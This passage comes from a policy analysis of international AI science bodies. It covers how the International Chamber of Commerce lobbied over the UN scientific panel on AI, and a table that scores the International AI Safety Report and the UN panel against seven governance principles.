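
### What business asked for

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents companies around the world, commented on an early draft of the panel's rules. Several of its requests resemble the IPAIS principles. The ICC wanted the panel to distil existing knowledge rather than do new research. It wanted scientists from the private sector to take part, because "much of the expertise on AI lies" there, and it described intellectual property rights as crucial to discussions of risk and impact. It also questioned what the draft meant by identifying "model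 biases".

The final resolution gave business some of what it wanted. It limits the panel to existing research and drops the reference to model biases. It allows company employees to serve but reserves no seats for them, and it does not mention intellectual property. The ICC had also welcomed a small expert committee of 20, but the Assembly chose a panel of 40.

This shows how a business lobby wanted to shape the panel, but not how far it succeeded. Governments had their own reasons to keep the panel from doing original research, which is expensive and would have competed with national institutes. The ICC also welcomed the disclosure of interests, which protects the panel from influence by companies as well as others. A critic could object that a ban on new research leaves the panel dependent on whatever developers choose to publish, which would benefit the ICC's members.

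### The two bodies against the seven principles

The table scores each body against the principles in the Carnegie summary. "Yes" means the body largely does what the principle asks, "partly" means it does so with a serious gap, and "no" means it does not do so or was designed to do something else. A "no" is not always a fault. The UN panel is scored "no" for its broad scope, which many of the proposal's critics would count in its favour.

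Some of the scores are debatable. For example, the UN panel gets a "yes" for global engagement because its members come from every region, but anyone who gives more weight to whether the US government trusts the panel would lower this to "partly". On these scores, the safety report is closer to the proposal because it largely meets three principles and the UN panel only one. Neither body meets the principle about corporate secrets, which the op-ed's plan for voluntary reporting by companies depended on.

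| Principle | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Global engagement** | **Partly.** Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers, but the United States is not listed among them and most writers work in Europe or North America. | **Yes.** Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, and 117 governments voted to appoint them. The United States voted against. |
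| **Science-led and expert-driven, without commercial bias** | **Yes.** Independent writers control the text. Companies comment on drafts but employ none of the writers. | **Partly.** Experts control the text, but four work for large American technology companies and the panel has not published members' interests. |
| **Focused on safety and security** | **Yes.** Since 2026 it has concentrated on risks at the frontier, although it still covers jobs and human autonomy. | **No.** Its mandate covers opportunities, risks and impacts across society, and excludes military AI. |
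| **Little entanglement with politics** | **Yes.** It makes no policy recommendations, and governments' nominees can advise but not veto. It does rely on British officials for support. | **Partly.** It has no regulatory power and governments do not approve its text, but they appointed its members in a contested vote and can decide its future. |
| **Independent, with stable funding** | **Partly.** The writers have full discretion, but the report depends heavily on one government's continued support. | **No.** It relies on voluntary contributions, and its secretariat wrote that it could not have done its work without the donors. |
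| **Impartial, meaning that it protects corporate intellectual property so that companies share detailed information** | **No.** It synthesizes existing research and does not serve as a confidential channel for companies. | **No.** The resolution creates no such channel and does not mention intellectual property. |
| **Internationally recognized benchmarks** | **Partly.** It compares results from existing tests and explains their weaknesses, but does not develop new ones. | **Partly.** It uses existing tests and reports that evaluation methods are underdeveloped, but its mandate is to synthesize research and not to produce new measures. |
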